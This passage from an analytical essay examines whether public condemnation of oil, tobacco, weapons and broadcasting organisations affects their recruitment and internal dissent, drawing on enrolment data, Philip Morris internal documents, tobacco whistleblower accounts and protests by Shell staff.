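Enrolment in petroleum engineering is a better test, because students choose the subject before any company decides whether to hire them. American records of degrees in it also go back to the 1950s, long before the climate movement. Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University, has surveyed petroleum engineering departments since 1992. He concluded that enrolment follows oil and gas prices with a lag of about two and a half years, according to a 2019 report in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Degrees peaked in 1958, in 1983 and, at more than 2,500, in 2017. The slump after 1983 began decades before campaigns for universities to sell their oil shares.

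Enrolment in petroleum degrees also followed oil prices in the latest boom and bust. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Students Lose Enthusiasm for Petroleum Degrees*, it reached a record 11,332 when oil cost around $100 a barrel, then slipped for the first time in 13 years after the price dropped to about $45. JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* reported that it was down to 6,263 by autumn 2017. Graduations fell later because most students who had already spent two or three years on the degree finished it.

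In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that students' decisions to study petroleum engineering no longer followed the oil price. Two outlets summarised its evidence differently. Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that the share of students enrolling in the subject fell by about half between 2016 and 2021, while the price of crude almost doubled. Business Insider wrote that the number of graduates fell by more than half.

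Both versions leave out the delay between oil prices and enrolment. If enrolment follows prices by two and a half years, the 2016 figure reflects the $100 oil of early 2014, and the 2021 figure reflects the much lower prices of early 2019. Students who graduated in 2021 had mostly chosen their subject in about 2017, soon after the crash. Heinze's price theory therefore predicts a steep fall between 2016 and 2021 even without stigma.

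Professors of petroleum engineering disagreed about whether oil prices still affected student numbers. In Rassenfoss's *History Matching of Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rates*, Mohan Kelkar of the University of Tulsa doubted that expensive oil would bring many students back. He said that companies were not investing much in new production and that teenagers kept hearing that fossil fuels had no future. Jennifer Miskimins of the Colorado School of Mines thought that student numbers were close to their lowest point and would rise again.

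Tom Blasingame, a former president of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, fitted a bell-shaped curve to graduations between 1970 and 2000. When he moved the curve forward about three decades and adjusted its height, it closely matched the recent boom and bust. If graduations fell in the same way after a boom in the 1980s, when few students can have worried about the climate, stigma need not explain as much of the recent fall. The match isn't conclusive, since the curve fitted the 1950s and 1960s badly, and one of Blasingame's colleagues doubted that such an exercise could predict anything.

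So far Miskimins has been closer to the truth than Kelkar. JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs* reported that only 660 students were due to graduate that year, compared with 2,615 in 2017. But the number in their first two years had risen by 13%, which the article attributed to strong demand for petroleum engineers. Hart Energy found that first-year numbers at 22 schools around the world grew from 535 in 2022 to 745 in 2024. *What's Going On in Petroleum Engineering Education?* (Lee, 2024) showed that total undergraduate numbers at Texas A&M University, one of the largest programmes, fell from 637 in autumn 2015 to 287 in spring 2023, then rose to 387 by autumn 2024.

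These numbers are still low. In early 2026, Miskimins, by then president of the society, wrote in JPT's *Energizing Tomorrow* that degrees were "greatly affected by oil prices", but she also expected a shortage of new engineers. Oil has not returned to its old price either, after inflation. The $80 that a barrel cost in late 2023 was worth about $62 in 2014 money, so it is unclear whether enrolment is lower than the oil price alone would explain.

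Stigma could still be keeping some students away. In JPT's *From Classroom to Oil Patch*, Miskimins said that even students near the end of the degree had friends who questioned their choice. Many departments had started teaching students how to talk to their peers about it. She also said that geology, geophysics and mining had trouble attracting students, and mining was worse off than petroleum. Young people may be avoiding any underground industry that seems old and dirty, not just the one climate campaigners condemn.

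Where students come from may also matter. The University of Texas Permian Basin, in an oil-producing region, now has more petroleum engineering undergraduates than the much better-known University of Oklahoma. Many of its students grew up around the business, and the head of its programme said that companies want local people who will stay. Friends presumably seldom disapprove in a town where many of them work in oil. This pattern would fit sorting by region, although students in west Texas also live near the jobs.

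The evidence on pay is similarly mixed. JPT's *Petroleum Engineering Tops Starting Salaries Among Engineering Majors* reported a projected average starting salary of $100,750 for 2026 graduates, the highest in any branch of engineering. Business Insider put petroleum graduates' pay at 40% above that of computer scientists. Part of this high pay could be a moral wage premium like the one Schneider and colleagues measured in the laboratory. But graduates would also want more money to enter an industry that lays people off when the oil price falls and might shrink permanently during their careers.

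There are also fewer graduates than jobs. Miskimins expected American universities to produce about 600 petroleum engineers in a year with roughly 1,200 openings. Companies have responded by hiring and training other kinds of engineers, which limits the damage a campaign can do by discouraging petroleum students.

### Bans on campus recruiters

Some campaigners have tried to stop oil companies from meeting students at all. On 28 September 2022, Birkbeck became the first British university to end fossil fuel recruitment on campus. Green (2022) wrote in *Birkbeck, University of London becomes first higher education institution to adopt Fossil Free Careers* that the policy barred oil, gas and mining companies from careers fairs, the university's jobs board, advertising and sponsorship. Green, who worked for People & Planet, added that 20 institutions already excluded tobacco companies.

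By December 2025, 18 British universities had adopted policies restricting fossil fuel recruitment, according to People & Planet's *Fossil Free Careers Victories*. At least seven of them specialise in art, design or music, so the industry probably did not rely on their graduates. Others adopted only part of what the campaign wanted. The University of Stirling's *Should fossil fuel recruiters be welcome at career fairs?* (2024) describes a compromise that bars fossil fuel, mining, arms and tobacco companies from careers events but keeps individual advice impartial. Some staff had worried about taking choices away from students.

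Universities can also lift their exclusions. Swansea dropped its exclusion of oil and gas companies in 2026 but kept the one on tobacco, as Montague (2026) reported in *Students horrified by uni oil and arms collab*. Even a strict ban leaves students free to apply for the jobs, which they can find without a careers fair. According to People & Planet's *Common FAQS*, a student can still discuss oil companies with a careers adviser and go on to work for one.

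People & Planet argues that bans can seriously weaken the industry, but it gives no figures for how many graduates joined oil companies before and after one. Researchers could compare where graduates in the same subject found work, at universities with and without a ban. But a university that adopts a ban probably already had more students who were avoiding oil, so the ban might not explain a difference. Most bans are also recent. Campaigners combine the moral case with a practical one. Green told universities that oil was a "dead-end industry" with few long-term prospects, and a student who believed this might avoid oil for the sake of her career.

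The campaign's supporters mostly don't expect sympathetic graduates to reform oil companies from inside. People & Planet says no number of well-meaning recruits could change the companies quickly enough. If so, discouraging them loses little, but if People & Planet is wrong, a successful ban would keep out some future dissenters.

There is better evidence that protests disrupt recruitment events. VICE's *Fossil Fuel Recruiters Are Being Chased Off Campuses All Over the UK*, by the climate campaigner Adam McGibbon, describes students driving BP and ExxonMobil out of a careers fair in Sheffield in 2019. Students at Oxford and Cambridge told him that BP and Shell had cancelled other events or moved them online. These accounts come from people who wanted the protests to work, and an online event may reach as many applicants as one held in person.

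A company can hire at its usual pace even during disruptive protests. In 1967, American students protested against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the war in Vietnam. At Harvard, 250 of them barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours, and at least 65 people were hurt in demonstrations at the University of Wisconsin. Yet TIME reported that Dow was signing up graduates at about the same pace as the year before.

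Dow may have been fairly easy for applicants to defend. Napalm brought in about 0.5% of its sales, and only about 100 of its 35,000 employees worked on it, so a chemist could join the company to make antifreeze or medicines. An oil company can't offer many jobs so unrelated to oil. The article also appeared before that year's recruitment ended. The number of people who signed doesn't show what kind of people they were. Dow might have filled the same number of places with less talented graduates, or with equally talented ones who had fewer doubts about the war.

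### What tobacco companies tell investors

Tobacco companies have admitted in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that their reputation might make hiring harder. Daube and Chapman (2016) collected these statements in *The problem with selling a lethal product*. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, warned that it "may be unable to attract and retain the best talent" because tobacco was becoming less socially acceptable. Reynolds American and Lorillard gave similar warnings and blamed the "health and social issues" associated with the industry. Chapman (2020) found the same warning in Altria's report for the third quarter of 2019.

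The companies' statements don't show that they know their staff are second-rate. Daube and Chapman, who drew that conclusion, have both campaigned against smoking. Companies list possible risks partly to protect themselves from investors, who may sue if something goes wrong without warning. Because leaving out a real risk can be expensive and including an unlikely one costs almost nothing, lawyers have every reason to include the warning and repeat it every year. Even a company with plenty of excellent applicants could truthfully say that it "may" have difficulty hiring. None of the warnings that Daube and Chapman quote includes figures for unfilled posts, rejected offers or the extra pay needed to hire people.

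A change in a company's warnings is more informative than the warnings themselves. In its 2015 annual report, British American Tobacco told shareholders that negative perceptions of the tobacco business had increased the effect of its recruitment risks, which it now listed among its principal risks. The directors must have considered the matter before making that change, although they still gave no evidence of an actual shortage.

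Applicants' behaviour would be better evidence, and Chapman gives one example. In 1994 an Australian recruitment consultant said that if he told ten qualified candidates that the employer was a tobacco company, five might not want the job. Even if his estimate was right, the company could still choose from the other five. Philip Morris also told potential recruits that it tended to reward employees more than other companies did. This fits the idea of a moral wage premium, but most employers want applicants to believe they offer better rewards than other companies, and cigarettes are profitable enough to fund high salaries anyway.

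Chapman also quotes a former employee who grew tired of having to defend the industry "at every dinner party we went to". Companies are more likely to discuss that kind of complaint privately, as Philip Morris did when it looked into staff morale, than in public filings.

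## What tobacco companies' internal papers show about their staff

Lawsuits by many smokers and states forced cigarette makers to hand over internal documents, including Philip Morris's private discussions of morale. The University of California, San Francisco keeps more than 14 million of these documents in a searchable public archive.

The archive contains far more of managers' writing about staff than of staff's own opinions. A factory worker's opinion usually survives only as part of a consultant's average or an executive's summary. McDaniel and Malone (2015), in *What Is Our Story?*, used 200 documents to study how Philip Morris employees reacted when the company changed its account of itself. They warn that they may have missed relevant papers, that companies may have destroyed or hidden some, and that the lawsuits never uncovered others.

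Lawyers also influenced what people wrote down. In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007), Wigand, the former head of research at Brown & Williamson, said that scientists at a 1989 meeting in Vancouver openly agreed that nicotine was addictive. He said a company lawyer who had not been there then cut the minutes from twelve pages to two and a half. Doubts raised at meetings like that may be missing from the archive, so the papers can prove that an objection existed but can't show how many people shared it.

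### Morale and the idea of leaving tobacco

In the spring of 1988, the public relations agency Burson-Marsteller drafted a message for Philip Morris to send to its employees. The family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, was suing Philip Morris and two other companies in Newark, New Jersey, and newspapers were reporting on old company documents that had come out in the case. SourceWatch's *Employee morale at Philip Morris* reproduces the draft. The caption dates it to 1998, but the document's record gives 11 April 1988, and the draft describes the trial as still under way.

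The draft blamed "anti-tobacco activists" for distorting fragments of a huge collection of papers. It admitted that the publicity was "not easy for any of us" and assured staff that the company had "nothing to fear from our history". The critics were attacking decisions by past executives, but the agency wanted every employee to feel accused, which is a way of encouraging staff to unite against the critics. The record's title refers to employee morale, which suggests that someone thought morale was a problem. But the draft doesn't measure morale, and it is only a suggested text that the company may not have sent.

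A few years later, in the early 1990s, senior managers seriously considered getting out of cigarettes, according to Smith and Malone's *Thinking the "unthinkable"* (2003). Health groups were pressing the company, and its food, beer and tobacco businesses were in conflict with one another. The managers' discussions focused on how far the anti-smoking movement had changed public attitudes. This is some of the best evidence that denormalisation affected people at the top of a condemned company, although they were also weighing its effect on the rest of the business.

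Smith, Offen and Malone trace Philip Morris's concern about its image to as early as 1990. It had bought the food company Kraft in a hostile takeover, and in 1994 its board rejected a plan to separate the food and tobacco businesses. The chief executive, Michael Miles, had come from Kraft, and Wall Street believed he favoured the split. He resigned less than a month after the board's decision, and the company said it was time for a leader with a background in tobacco.

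Philip Morris's management chose to improve the company's image. In December 1993 a consultant advised the company to escape the stigma of tobacco by changing its name, and in November 2001 it announced that it would ask shareholders to rename it Altria. In *The wolf changes its sheepskin*, Chapman, Landman and colleagues point out that the 1993 plan listed employees as its first target audience, and they infer that working for Philip Morris made people ashamed. They may be right, but almost any company would want its staff to hear about a new name first.

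### Three people who disclosed what they knew

While executives were considering the company's image, three insiders were deciding whether to reveal what they knew. All three had doubts years before the public heard from them.

Victor DeNoble joined Philip Morris in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would be less harmful to the heart. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble*, he recalled being excited that a tobacco company wanted a safer product. His rats learned to press a lever for nicotine. When the company's president toured the laboratory in 1983 and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive, a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In April 1984 managers closed the laboratory, explaining that its work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

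In 1985 DeNoble asked Philip Morris for permission to publish, and the company refused. He thought it unacceptable to suppress research just because the company disliked the results, so the next year he and a colleague submitted two papers anyway and presented other results at a conference. A company lawyer then warned him that he had broken his lifelong secrecy agreement. Accusations that the companies had lied were not yet prominent in the press.

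Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble around February 1994, and he told them about the secrecy agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the head of the FDA then revealed the existence of one of DeNoble's studies at a congressional hearing. According to SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, Congress released him from the agreement before he spoke publicly. He testified on 28 April.

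Merrell Williams, who never worked for a tobacco company, was nearly penniless in 1988 when he took a job at a Louisville law firm sorting Brown & Williamson's documents for use in lawsuits. He had no history of protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013), but what he read outraged him and he began hoarding documents at home. In 1990, he decided that he had a moral duty to tell the world about them.

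He waited at least two more years before taking the matter to a lawyer. The firm laid him off in 1992, and he then had heart surgery, which he blamed on smoking and the stress of the job. He went to the lawyer only after the surgery, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). His account of his motives comes partly from court pleadings, in which he had reason to emphasise his conscience. The Independent's *Stealing the Truth* adds that a lawyer who was suing the industry later bought him a $110,000 house and a sailing boat.

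Wigand started at Brown & Williamson in January 1989, also hoping to develop a safer cigarette. Within about a year he had seen the Vancouver minutes rewritten, and the parent company had moved the safer-cigarette work to Britain. He stayed for three more years. He had a $300,000 salary, a mortgage and a daughter who needed good medical insurance, and he knew how the industry treated defectors. In 1992 he objected to coumarin in pipe tobacco, which a government report had classified as a carcinogen. His boss said removing the coumarin would hurt sales. The company fired Wigand in March 1993.

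Wigand testified that he then wanted only to forget Brown & Williamson. But the company sued him that September for telling a colleague his salary, stopped his severance pay and health cover, and restored them only when he signed a stricter secrecy agreement. When congressional staff asked for his help in 1994, he told them he would need a subpoena. He reported the contact to the company, as the agreement required, and anonymous callers then threatened his daughters.

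In April 1994 Wigand watched seven tobacco executives, including his old boss, swear to Congress that nicotine was not addictive. He called this the "last straw", and in May he began secretly advising the FDA. He recorded an interview with the television programme 60 Minutes in August 1995, after seeing some of the documents Williams had taken. That November he testified under subpoena in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry.

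| Person | First serious doubts or objections | First disclosure of what he knew | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeNoble | By 1985 | 1986 to scientists, 1994 to Congress | Closure of his laboratory, a new job, then a request from the FDA and release from secrecy |
| Williams | By 1990 | After his layoff in 1992, through a lawyer | Unemployment and heart surgery |
| Wigand | 1989 | 1994 to the FDA in secret, 1995 on the record | Dismissal, a lawsuit, threats, official requests and the executives' testimony |

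None of the three said that public disapproval had shamed him into disclosing what he knew. They had seen the evidence themselves, and each had lost his position before he disclosed anything, so his employer had less power over him. An earlier subpoena had not been enough to make Wigand talk. The Justice Department sent it in 1993, about fire-safe cigarettes, and he answered it with a company lawyer present.

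Public condemnation probably helped DeNoble and Wigand indirectly. By 1994 it was politically possible for the FDA and Congress to investigate the industry, which gave both men somebody to tell. Wigand said he would have come forward years earlier if the law had protected his family. He was arguing for a whistleblower protection bill at the time, so he had reason to stress this, but his daughter did need treatment, and public contempt for his employer would not have paid for it.

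DeNoble and Wigand also took their jobs because they hoped to make cigarettes less dangerous. If a stronger stigma had deterred them, regulators would have lost two of their best informants. But we know about these men because they spoke out. Some of their colleagues presumably learned similar things and kept quiet, and three famous cases can't show how condemnation affected those colleagues.

### A new story for employees

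In the mid-1990s Philip Morris executives told staff that the company was winning, both in the market and in court. The chief executive, Geoff Bible, said, "If you're right, and you fight, you win!" In 1996, as more states sued and public opinion worsened, executives began planning to present the company as responsible. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes the company's change of tactics in the late 1990s to legal losses as well as public opinion, so stigma does not fully explain it.

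Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, argued that the company had to persuade its own employees that it had changed before it could persuade the public. He and his colleagues wanted staff to repeat the new story to friends and neighbours. According to *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns*, the company also intended the programme to improve public attitudes towards "the people who work for it".

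Philip Morris first hired consultants to find out what employees thought. The consultants held focus groups and interviews with 401 people from across the group, who said that honesty, integrity and social responsibility were important but did not describe the company especially well. A 1998 survey of the American cigarette business alone had different results. Staff there rated their company 3.8 for social responsibility and 3.7 for ethics on a scale from 1 to 5, but gave only 2.8 to the statement that people could believe what senior management said and 2.3 to the statement that morale was good.

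The cigarette staff may have rated their company's ethics highly because outside criticism made them defend it, or because people who disapproved of it had left or never joined. The focus groups included people from the food and beer businesses and were about the parent company, so the comparison is loose. The survey also doesn't explain why morale was so poor. Staff may have been tired of public hostility, but they clearly didn't trust their bosses, and that alone can make people miserable at work.

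Philip Morris launched the new story in 1999, promising "societal alignment", meaning it would adapt to society's expectations, and "constructive engagement" with its critics. In 2000 it acknowledged that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive. This was a real concession after decades of denial, but managers had to explain it to employees who had heard the opposite for years. An employee manual from 1979 had called smoking and health an "open question". The company now told staff that its views had evolved. McDaniel and Malone call this false because the company had known for 50 years that cigarettes killed people.

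Executives also blamed a "bunker mentality", saying the company had been so defensive under attack that it stopped listening to society. Two of them had denied this to a journalist in 1996, when admitting it would have been embarrassing. If the later account is right, it is a rare admission by managers that condemnation had made them unite against their critics. But it was also a convenient excuse, because it made deception sound like poor communication. The phrase also wrongly suggests that the company had withdrawn, when it had spent those years lobbying politicians and disputing the science.

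Many employees were not convinced. Parrish had expected some to see the policy as a "rollover strategy" that gave critics whatever they wanted, and others to assume that it would pass and the "good old days" would return. After a year he told staff that most of them still did not think managers and employees had fully accepted the new ideas. When the company showed employees a television advertisement explaining that light cigarettes were no safer than others, most disliked it. One asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" The company broadcast it largely unchanged from 2003 to 2005.

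In 2002 a consultant interviewed 25 senior employees. Several said that lower-level staff, especially hourly workers, did not understand or believe in the company's focus on responsibility, and some worried that preventing youth smoking would eventually put the company out of business. The evidence about hourly workers is second-hand, and the senior employees may have been attributing their own doubts to them. McDaniel and Malone conclude that even tobacco employees sensed a contradiction between responsibility and selling deadly products. Some did, but an employee who complains about losing customers may just want the company to keep selling cigarettes as before.

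### Employees who took the new story seriously

Philip Morris's main evidence of its new responsibility was a department for preventing youth smoking, which it set up in 1998. The department invited employees to send in ideas and offered $250 and a plaque for any that it used. Between 1999 and 2002 it received between 180 and 240 ideas, and some of them went much further than the company wanted:

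- support a minimum smoking age of 21 throughout the country, which became federal law in 2019
- fine shops that sold cigarettes to minors and suspend their right to sell tobacco
- run a television commercial in which a child who is offered a cigarette sees his future self using an oxygen tank
- reward children who stayed smoke-free, as shown by nicotine tests, with points towards clothes or college
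- stop producing cigarettes and close the factories.

Three ideas won awards: sponsoring a television documentary about raising resilient children, advertising a school course in an education newspaper, and sending materials to religious organisations. The company was unlikely to lose many customers through any of them. It marked most of the rejected suggestions "currently out of scope", and McDaniel and Malone could not find out why.

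Most suggestion schemes reject nearly everything, so a success rate below 2% does not by itself reflect badly on the company. Some employees may also have been joking, and whoever proposed closing the factories can't have expected recognition for it. Others combined reform with loyalty. One wanted the government to require photo cards for buying tobacco and to issue them only to people who gave up their right to sue the companies. Still, several of the rejected ideas closely resembled what public health groups were asking for. Some employees of a heavily stigmatised company were willing to make radical proposals when managers invited them to, even though the workforce had supposedly united against its critics.

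### The Corporate Responsibility Task Force

Senior staff had a similar experience. In *The Big Why*, McDaniel and Malone (2012) used 150 documents to follow a task force that Philip Morris's American cigarette business created in late 2000. The business's chief executive, Mike Szymanczyk, had decided that the company was out of line with society's expectations, mainly because so many states were suing it. The task force's 23 members were outside consultants and high-ranking employees whom senior management had chosen for their progressive views. Szymanczyk asked them to "redefine the role of a corporation in American society" and told them that nothing was off limits, although a company lawyer reviewed all their documents.

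The members, who were vice-presidents and directors, struggled to say what good their company did for society, a question they called "The Big Why". Several times they asked, "Why do we exist?", but they found no answer that satisfied them. A senior manager admitted that nobody except smokers saw any social value in the product. The members considered citing the pleasure of smoking but were uneasy about it, and one said that something about the word "pleasure" "gives me pause".

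The task force also discussed whether the company should apologise. At their first meeting, members watched focus groups in which people from the public said they wanted an apology. In January 2001 the task force listed arguments on both sides. An apology might heal an old wound and would fit the company's stated belief in integrity, but nobody could predict how emotionally hard it would be, and one member warned that it would seem insincere unless the company changed how it did business. A draft presentation to senior management included the question of reconciling with the past, but later drafts left it out. In its final recommendations, the task force suggested "telling our story" instead.

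The most radical proposal was to advertise only to people who had already chosen to smoke. Under it, Philip Morris would have kept its brands out of any magazine with young readers and restricted displays in shops that young people used. The task force put a weaker version into a statement of principles, which it revised repeatedly after comments from senior managers, lawyers and other staff.

| Draft (2001) | Pledge on marketing | Pledge on social value |
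|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Keep marketing minimally visible to minors | Create social as well as economic value |
| 11 April | Look for ways to make marketing less visible | Provide both to society and everyone with a stake in the company |
| 22 April | Market responsibly to adult smokers | Provide both to the parent company |
| 21 May | Avoid appealing to non-smokers, and encourage smokers who want to quit | Provide both to the parent company |
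| 6 June | Neither advocate smoking nor discourage quitting | Provide both to society, with an acceptable return for the parent company |
| Final version, autumn | Market responsibly to adults who choose to smoke | Provide returns to the parent company |

The May draft on marketing was stronger than the one before it, but the final version committed the company to very little. In July 2001 the task force recommended second-hand smoke, cigarette litter and supplier management as priorities. About a decade later the company's website described its work on litter and sustainable farming but did not mention second-hand smoke.

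The meeting notes seldom record who argued for what, or why a proposal failed. McDaniel and Malone could establish only that changes tended to follow consultation with senior management. They want governments to phase out or radically change the cigarette business, so they may also be inclined to see a crisis of conscience where the participants saw ordinary planning. But the participants discussed whether to apologise for the company's past, which is hard to explain as ordinary planning.

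Philip Morris executives had earlier told staff to fight and win, but condemnation and lawsuits together started an argument inside the company. Management controlled how it ended, keeping the language of responsibility and dropping the proposals that threatened sales. That language cost the company little and gave employees something to say when friends criticised their jobs. The company later helped smokers quit too, but the team responsible stated that its role was "not to convince adult smokers that they should quit", according to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*.

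In Hirschman's terms, these employees had voice but little bargaining power. In the documents that McDaniel and Malone describe, nobody threatens to resign over a rejected proposal. Managers had chosen the task force's members and kept the final decision. An employee who raised the same concerns a year later would have heard that the company had already listened and changed.

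## Case studies in oil, weapons, banking and broadcasting

Philip Morris let its employees debate the company's future, then dropped the ideas that threatened sales. Managers at a South Korean public broadcaster treated internal critics more harshly, taking work away from journalists who agreed with the public's complaints.

### A South Korean broadcaster

For *Intraorganizational Dynamics in Organizational Stigmatization*, Noh and Yu studied archives and did 91 interviews with 65 current and former journalists at the broadcaster, which they call PB. The study covers the presidencies of Lee Myung-bak (2008–2013) and Park Geun-hye (2013–2017), who tried to control the media, and Moon Jae-in, who took office in 2017 and mostly left it alone. The change of government let Noh and Yu check whether the public would forgive PB once its political patrons had gone.

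PB began with an event stigma because audiences thought it had become too close to an authoritarian government. Some staff, whom Noh and Yu call stigma opponents, rejected the criticism and wanted PB to support the government's goals. Others, the stigma sympathisers, agreed with it, felt ashamed and wanted to win back respect for PB.

The opponents and sympathisers first fought over how to respond to the criticism, and then over who controlled the news. The opponents held the stronger positions and had powerful outside allies. They recruited new staff and moved sympathisers to other jobs. The sympathisers had weaker outside allies, so they relied on shaming and shunning colleagues who had sided with management, and quietly subverting the new ways of working.

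The opponents won both fights, and PB denied that it had done anything wrong. Sympathisers who had lost control of their work stopped caring about it or left. PB therefore kept producing the kind of journalism that had offended its audience, and people came to condemn the broadcaster itself, not just its links to one government. By the time the political climate favoured the sympathisers, they could not restore the old practices, and the public still disapproved. A later article on the case, *Defiance and Sympathy* (2024), adds that people who were neutral at first joined the condemnation, and that the organisation declined.

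This is the clearest published account of internal critics losing ground while outsiders attack their employer, but it's less clear that the attack weakened them. They lost because managers could hire and reassign people and had the government's support. A government that wants a friendly broadcaster may want obedient journalists whether or not the public is complaining. Testing whether the attack mattered would require a similar broadcaster, under the same government, that the public had not condemned. The case is better evidence that the opposite happens: managers silence the internal critics, and the organisation then attracts more condemnation because nobody is left to correct it.

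The case also complicates the wage model, in which workers sort themselves, because managers at PB did some of the sorting. A journalist who disliked the coverage but was willing to stay and argue could end up in a job where her opinion of the news made no difference.

*Forsaking an Organization in Favor of Another* (Yu and Noh, 2024) examines producers who lost faith in South Korea's public broadcasters. At first the producers found it hard to admit this to one another. Once experienced producers had changed their minds, the new opinion spread to junior ones and led to an "exodus". Departures can therefore come suddenly after years of apparent loyalty, and may depend on what a few respected colleagues do.

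### BP after the Gulf spill

In April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Over the next three months BP's well released as much as 184 million gallons of oil. The company lost about half its market value, and morale among its employees fell sharply.

In *Co-creating Relationship Repair*, Petriglieri (2015) followed BP executives during and after the spill. They had identified with the company but now doubted whether its values matched their own. She examined how people with such mixed feelings come to identify with an employer again, and she describes the repair as something employee and employer create together.

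Executives who had done well at BP became less securely attached to it, at least for a time, whereas closing-ranks theory would have predicted that being under attack would make them more attached. However, they were reacting to the deaths and the oil spill as well as to public anger, and an executive who doubts her employer may never tell anyone. If repairing the attachment does depend on both sides, managers probably go through a period after a disaster when they haven't decided what they think, and critics might find them easier to talk to then than a year later.

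### Dissent at Shell

Shell's internal disagreements have been more public. Several clean-energy executives left in December 2020, a few weeks before the company was due to present its strategy for moving to cleaner energy. One of them, Marc van Gerven, had run its solar, storage and onshore wind businesses. Four people familiar with the matter described a split between executives who wanted to leave oil faster and top managers who preferred to stay close to the existing path, according to OGV Energy's *Shell executives quit amid discord over green push*, which reproduces a Financial Times report. Shell insisted that it was strengthening its team for the move to net-zero emissions, according to Upstream's *'Mindset not there'* (2020).

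In May 2022 Caroline Dennett, a safety consultant, stopped working for Shell after 11 years and explained why in an e-mail to 1,400 people there. Taylor (2022) reported in *Big oil consultant resigns with scathing email to 1,400 executives* that Dennett cited warnings from the United Nations and the International Energy Agency against new oil and gas extraction. She also cited Shell's own safety programme, Goal Zero, which promised to "do no harm". Shell replied that it would meet its target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and that the world would need oil and gas for decades. As a contractor, Dennett gave up a client rather than a job at Shell.

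The best-known protest came from employees who were not resigning. Wael Sawan became chief executive of Shell in January 2023, and in June he told investors that the company would slow its spending on renewable energy. He also abandoned a plan to reduce oil production every year until 2030. In September, Lisette de Heiden and Wouter Drinkwaard, who worked in the low-carbon division, posted an open letter to him on Shell's internal website. They wrote that Shell's ambition to lead the energy transition was "the reason we work here", and that they hoped the June announcements had given the wrong impression.

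OE Digital's *Shell CEO Comes Under Pressure from Within on Renewables Shift* reported that the letter had more than 80,000 views and 1,000 likes and started a long exchange of comments. The likes are a better guide to support than the views, since many readers were probably just curious and some may have opened the letter more than once. Sawan joined the discussion, writing that there were "no easy answers" and that he was proud of supplying affordable and secure energy.

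Sawan did not change the strategy. A few weeks later he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that shareholders would have to judge whether Shell's low-carbon projects were worth investing in, according to OGV Energy's *Shell CEO Doubles Down on Renewable Cuts Despite Internal Pushback*. In late October the company announced it would cut 200 jobs from the low-carbon division and review another 130. Bousso (2023), in *Shell Cuts Low-carbon Jobs, Scales Back Hydrogen in Overhaul by CEO*, put the division's staff at about 1,300, so it could lose about a quarter of them. The cuts shrank the part of Shell that the letter had come from, but they followed from a plan Sawan had announced before anyone wrote to him, and there is no reason to think he was punishing the people who wrote it.

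Several senior people had also left the division since June or were about to. The threat of further exits gave the remaining dissenters little leverage, because a company that already plans to shrink a division loses little when people resign, and may even save redundancy pay. One of the leavers, Oliver Bishop, took the same hydrogen job at BP, so not everyone who left Shell was leaving the oil industry.

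In the passages that journalists quoted, de Heiden and Drinkwaard appealed to Shell's promises rather than to its critics, although the campaign group Fossil Free London had picketed the company's London headquarters all summer. The executives who left in 2020 reportedly disagreed with management about how fast to pursue a goal they shared. Dennett also appealed to Shell's promises, but her case was close to the protesters' as well. In a LinkedIn post that Taylor quoted, she said that Shell's oil and gas extraction was causing "extreme harms". She also urged others in the industry to "walk away while there's still time", according to Common Dreams.

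Outside pressure may have helped the employees who wrote the letter, even though they did not appeal to it. Shell would probably have been slower to promise net-zero emissions without outside criticism, and the promise allowed employees to object without siding with people who wanted the company gone. If so, campaigners might do more to help dissent inside a company by getting it to make a public commitment than by appealing to its staff directly. A commitment also attracts recruits who believe in it and who will have a grievance if the company abandons it.

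The campaigners who reacted to the letter had little to offer the people who wrote it. In Euronews' *‘Deep concern’* (2023), Joanna Warrington of Fossil Free London asked Shell's staff to leak sensitive information, or to make a public statement and quit. Clare Farrell of Extinction Rebellion told Common Dreams that Shell's leaders could not be relied on to change because Shell was a fossil fuel company, not an energy company. Farrell may be right, and the outcome of the letter supports her. But an employee who wanted to keep her job and go on arguing for wind farms would have heard from these campaigners only that she was wasting her time.

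### Weapons scientists at Livermore

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has designed nuclear weapons since 1952. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was an anti-nuclear activist when he debated one of its scientists at a high school and found that he liked and respected his opponent. Three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore to study the people who worked there, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. He stayed for two and a half years. Yee (1998) notes in a review, also titled *Nuclear Rites*, that Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* relies on interviews because the laboratory's secrecy prevented him from watching the work.

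Most of the scientists justified their work as deterrence. They believed their bombs would prevent a war and nobody would ever use them, so they saw nuclear weapons as quite different from napalm. Gusterson found that their politics varied. About three-quarters were active Christians, and some had marched against the Vietnam War.

The weapons scientists talked more about physics than about politics. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), one called the laboratory "the ultimate toy shop", and most mentioned only in passing what their weapons could do to people. Gusterson thought this passion for invention could hold the scientists together when outsiders questioned their mission.

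These habits resemble the defences that Ashforth and Kreiner described in stigmatised occupations, but at Livermore they can't simply have been a response to attack. The laboratory was about three decades old when the anti-nuclear movement peaked in the 1980s. It already had its own ways of turning newcomers into weapons scientists, including security checks, secret work and nuclear tests, which Gusterson treats as rites of passage. He writes that the laboratory reshapes its employees' "identities and imaginations", in a passage from the book quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation.

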